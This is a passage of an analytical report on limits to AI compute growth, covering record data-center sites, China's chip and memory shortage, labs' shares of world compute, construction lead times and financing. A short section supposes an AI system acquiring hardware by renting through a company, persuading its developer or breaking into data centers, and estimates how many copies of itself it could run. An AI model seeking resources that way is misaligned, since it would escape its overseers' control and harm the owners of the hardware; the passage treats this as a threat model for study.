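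The record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The table shows some of the record holders, with Epoch AI's projections for 2027 and 2028.

| Site | Date | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | June 2025 | 300,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 760,000 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1,500,000 |
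| Google Goodnight | October 2027 (projected) | 2,000,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 (projected) | 3,500,000 |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 (projected) | 3,700,000 |

The record for data center power has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity, which has doubled every seven. These rates equal annual growth of 2.3× for power and 3.3× for computing capacity. The ratio between them is about 1.4, which matches the 40% annual improvement in chips' energy efficiency that explains the difference. New Carlisle has the most power for computing equipment, at 1,037 MW, while Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, with 946 MW.

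Both trends may be about to slow. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 million H100e in November 2026 would give 6 million by January 2028, but Hyperion should have only 3.7 million by then. The largest planned site by power, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, while the ten-month trend would pass 3,000 MW by then. Such sites take about two years to build, so a larger rival for early 2028 would probably be visible already. Owners could still beat the projections by installing better chips or expanding existing sites. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, and by November it estimated that the site had 1.5 million.

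### China has the power but not the chips

China has plentiful electricity. The technology analyst Rui Ma reported in Fortune (2025), after touring China's AI hubs, that people there took the availability of energy for granted. SemiAnalysis calculates that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. If power were the main limit on AI computing, Chinese data centers should be among the largest in the world.

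Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of China's largest, but it has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. That percentage implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e. Using Epoch AI's other estimate of 1.5 million, the share would be about 5%.

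Cottier and Bye identified the buildings likely to hold AI chips by their dense cooling equipment. Colored streaks in the images showed that some fans were turning, a sign that the buildings were in use. The researchers could not see the chips, so they inferred the models from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

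Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's power capacity at 170 MW. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much and, if the Chinese site has 7% of its computing power, also gets about 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt. More electricity alone would not close the gap in computing power, because Huawei would need about 1.5 million 910C chips to match Colossus 2 and had sold only 907,000 to all customers by the end of March 2026.

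Huawei cannot make enough chips mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI's longer report behind that article puts the totals at 880,000 and 23 million H100 equivalents. Export controls block most foreign HBM, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to produce their own. Huawei has partly designed around the shortage. About half of its 2026 chips probably use slower, more plentiful memory and specialize in processing users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed.

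With Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By then Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined advantage of about 100 to 1. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied.

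Recent reports from China are consistent with this. Huawei has reportedly postponed selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger. The whole project is supposed to draw on the order of a gigawatt.

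*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's power buildout could still narrow the gap with the United States. Abundant power makes inefficient chips more practical, but Huawei's output limits how many China can use. China's case is unusual because export controls created much of the chip shortage. It shows that plentiful power alone is not enough, but it does not establish that the United States has enough power.

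### The binding constraint in late 2026

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably limits AI chip production more than any other input in both China and the US. Epoch AI's evidence is firmest for China, where Huawei would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The evidence that HBM was scarce for US chip designers in 2025 is also strong. Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027, but this could prove wrong if suppliers expand faster or demand weakens.

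Power is already the main limit on some US projects, especially where developers cannot get a grid connection or a transformer. It is less clear whether power limits the national total. The December 2025 article is not an official forecast, and Epoch AI has not published an update to its 2024 ranking.

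## How fast one actor could expand its hardware

Shortages of memory and power limit how much computing hardware the world can add each year, but one company's hardware can grow faster than the world's total. The company can take a larger share of the chips that exist or are already on order, which can be quick but is limited by the number of those chips. It can also pay for more factories and data centers. That takes years, but there is no fixed limit on how much it can add.

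### Taking a larger share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute five frontier labs were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last two columns below compare its median estimates with the compute then in operation worldwide, which Josh You puts at roughly 16 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

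| Lab | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of world total | Growth that would take the whole total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 9× |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 10× |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 13× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 16× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 26× |

Ten times OpenAI's compute would have been about 17 million H100e, slightly more than all the AI compute in operation, which was about 16 million H100e. That total assumes that chips begin operating one quarter after their sale. If the delay is two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million, and OpenAI could have grown at most sevenfold.

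Within that ceiling, a lab can expand by renting existing hardware instead of waiting for construction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal added nothing to the world's supply, and it depended on SpaceX being willing to give up the machines, which other owners may not be. Google and Meta hold about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it for their own products, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. By May 2026, competition for the rest had helped raise hourly chip rental prices by about 30% since the start of the year.

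Demand from ordinary users may push prices up further. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, which make up about 40% of all AI compute, could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a large open model, if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which coding agents can reach, the estimate was only 500 million tokens per second, because the chips must reread stored data about the whole input each time they produce a token.

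Emberson and Sevilla estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. They found demand growing about 10× a year, while supply grew 3.4× a year. The demand figures are rough because they come from indirect evidence, such as Google's published totals and the token use of software engineers at large companies, and nobody outside the labs knows how large the models processing those tokens are. If demand is really growing faster than supply, anyone who wants a larger share of the world's chips will have to outbid a growing number of other users.

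OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's stock has grown. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You gives a hypothetical example in which the two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5× a year, in line with recent chip sales, they reach 80% in about three years.

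Soon after that, the labs' computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 1.49× a year, so for compute to keep growing 4× a year, spending would have to grow by 4/1.49, or about 2.7×, a year. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the large cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. If spending grew 2.7× a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach nearly $20 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

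### Having more built

A lab that wants more than its share of existing supply has to wait for construction. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimated these waits in a September 2025 newsletter post for Epoch AI. The middle column below gives a lab's total investment in compute when each constraint becomes important, not the price of the item itself.

| What the lab needs | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
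|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Factories take longest because they require several slow steps in sequence. To upgrade an existing factory, a chipmaker orders machines that take 12 to 18 months to arrive, installs them, and then adjusts the process until few chips are defective. A new factory also needs a building, which has taken about 2.5 years in the United States, and permits, which can add years. Epoch AI later measured about 2.1 years for a gigawatt data center, which is within the range in the table.

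Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time. They are less certain of the size of this effect than of its direction. Near the end of the post, they say the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months", which doesn't match the year they give elsewhere.

Edelman and Ho apply the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and was expanding it 2.2× a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

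The length of the delay depends on whether investors wait to see what each expansion earns before they pay for the next. If a lab orders each expansion before the previous one is finished, longer lead times only postpone deliveries. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a little less than two tenfold increases, so the trillion-dollar date would slip by about two years, to 2032. Edelman and Ho assume that investors do wait, so the delays add up. If OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time, with the first step taking a year and each later step taking four months longer than the last, it reaches $1 trillion in late 2034, close to their date.

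By November 2026, compute spending at the two leading labs showed no slowdown. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3× a year. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

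These figures are only a weak test of the lead-time argument, because higher rental prices account for some of the extra spending and both labs grew partly by taking a larger share of chips that others had ordered. World chip sales are a better test of how fast the industry can build, and their growth has been fairly steady since 2024. If lead times slow growth, the effect should appear as the labs run out of capacity to take from others.

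OpenAI's own plans suggest some slowing. It ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, after tripling capacity in each of the previous two years, and forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5× a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used an earlier OpenAI spending forecast in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

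### Whether money runs out first

Investors have been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, and lenders committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's promise and ranks behind the rest for repayment. The remaining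 $15.2 billion of the debt pays for data centers at five sites, and Google provides similar support for it.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute. The chip deal supports this because its lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so deliveries set the pace. The five data centers are also being built at the same time, and several developers each contributed a site that already had power and permits. Neither arrangement requires investors to wait for the results of one expansion before funding another.

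The study is weaker evidence about later years. Fifty billion dollars is about 5% of a year's capital spending on AI, and the deals needed the support of much larger companies. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028, which would cost roughly $900 billion at the prices paid in Anthropic's project.

Anthropic's own plans are of similar size. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also intends to set up its own data centers. A week later, an amended filing put its total planned spending above $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Even if all $448 billion went to compute, spending that began at $40 billion a year and quadrupled annually would use it up by late 2028, so Anthropic would have to commit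 far more than it has disclosed to stay on its present trend.

The actor would also need the revenue to pay for the hardware. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to keep lenders interested. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

### If the actor is an AI system

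An AI system trying to get more hardware would face the same limits as a company, including the memory shortage and the two-year wait for a gigawatt data center. If it could earn or raise money, it could outbid other customers, as Anthropic does, but it could not get more hardware than the world has.

Epoch AI's data show how large the pool of existing machines is, but not how easily an AI could gain access to it. An AI might rent chips through a company, persuade its developer to give it more, or break into data centers. None of these requires a new factory, so the long lead times for building factories would not slow them down. How easily an AI could do any of them depends on security and oversight.

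Emberson and Sevilla assume that users will accept no fewer than 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the estimated 500 million tokens per second is enough for about 14 million simultaneous sessions with very long inputs. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 that controlled a tenth of the GB200 and GB300 chips could therefore run about 1.4 million copies of itself. The leading models are probably larger, so they could run fewer copies.

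### Ways to shorten the wait

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI could help build more chip factories and data centers (chip production), design better chips (chip technology) or improve the programs that run on existing chips (software). The lead times above apply fully to chip production, partly to chip technology and hardly at all to software.

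Construction can go faster than usual. xAI finished Colossus 1, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Edelman and Ho say such a project typically takes one to two years. But xAI sped up building and installation, not chip manufacturing. A site like Colossus 1 would use less than 3% of the computing power the industry sold in the third quarter of 2025. If every developer built that quickly, chip production would soon limit them all.

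A government could go further with a crash program. It could waive environmental reviews, which took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, and start permitting before the money was in place. It could also order phone makers to give up logic wafers or assign private data centers to a single project, which would concentrate existing supply very quickly. New factory equipment would still take a year or more to arrive, unless the government could also speed up the companies that make it. Edelman and Ho acknowledge there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

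Robots might eventually build data centers and factories faster than people do, but the robots themselves have to be made in factories. An AI that relied on robots would therefore have to wait for robot production to expand before it could expand chip production. In a report that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière used comparable industries, factory construction times, and the supply of components to estimate how fast robot production could grow.

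Better chip designs take effect sooner, because existing factories can often make them. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. The shift to more powerful TPUs raised computing power per chip by about 20%. An improved design would also spread quickly, since most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. It would still have to compete for packaging and memory, so at present the most useful design would need less high-bandwidth memory for the same work.

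Software can increase output without a wait for new hardware. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Emberson and Sevilla calculate that this lets the same chips produce 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running AI agents grew faster than computing power, which grew 2.6×. Gains like those from speculative decoding may explain part of the difference. Newer chips also contributed, because they move data to and from memory faster, and agents depend heavily on that.

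A lab can install better software on all its chips within days. If OpenAI had made its programs ten times as efficient at the end of 2025, the gain would have been about as large as from taking over every AI chip in the world. We can't derive a limit on such improvements from the hardware data, but hardware may limit how fast researchers find them, because testing ideas takes compute. In a model that Whitfill and colleagues build on this assumption, halving the growth of research compute also halves the growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete.

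As they point out, that result assumes that software alone can't produce rapid progress. They also sketch a version in which algorithms improve through both experiments and researchers' labor. If AI systems supplied that labor, it could grow much faster than any human workforce, and software could keep improving quickly even while the supply of chips grew slowly.
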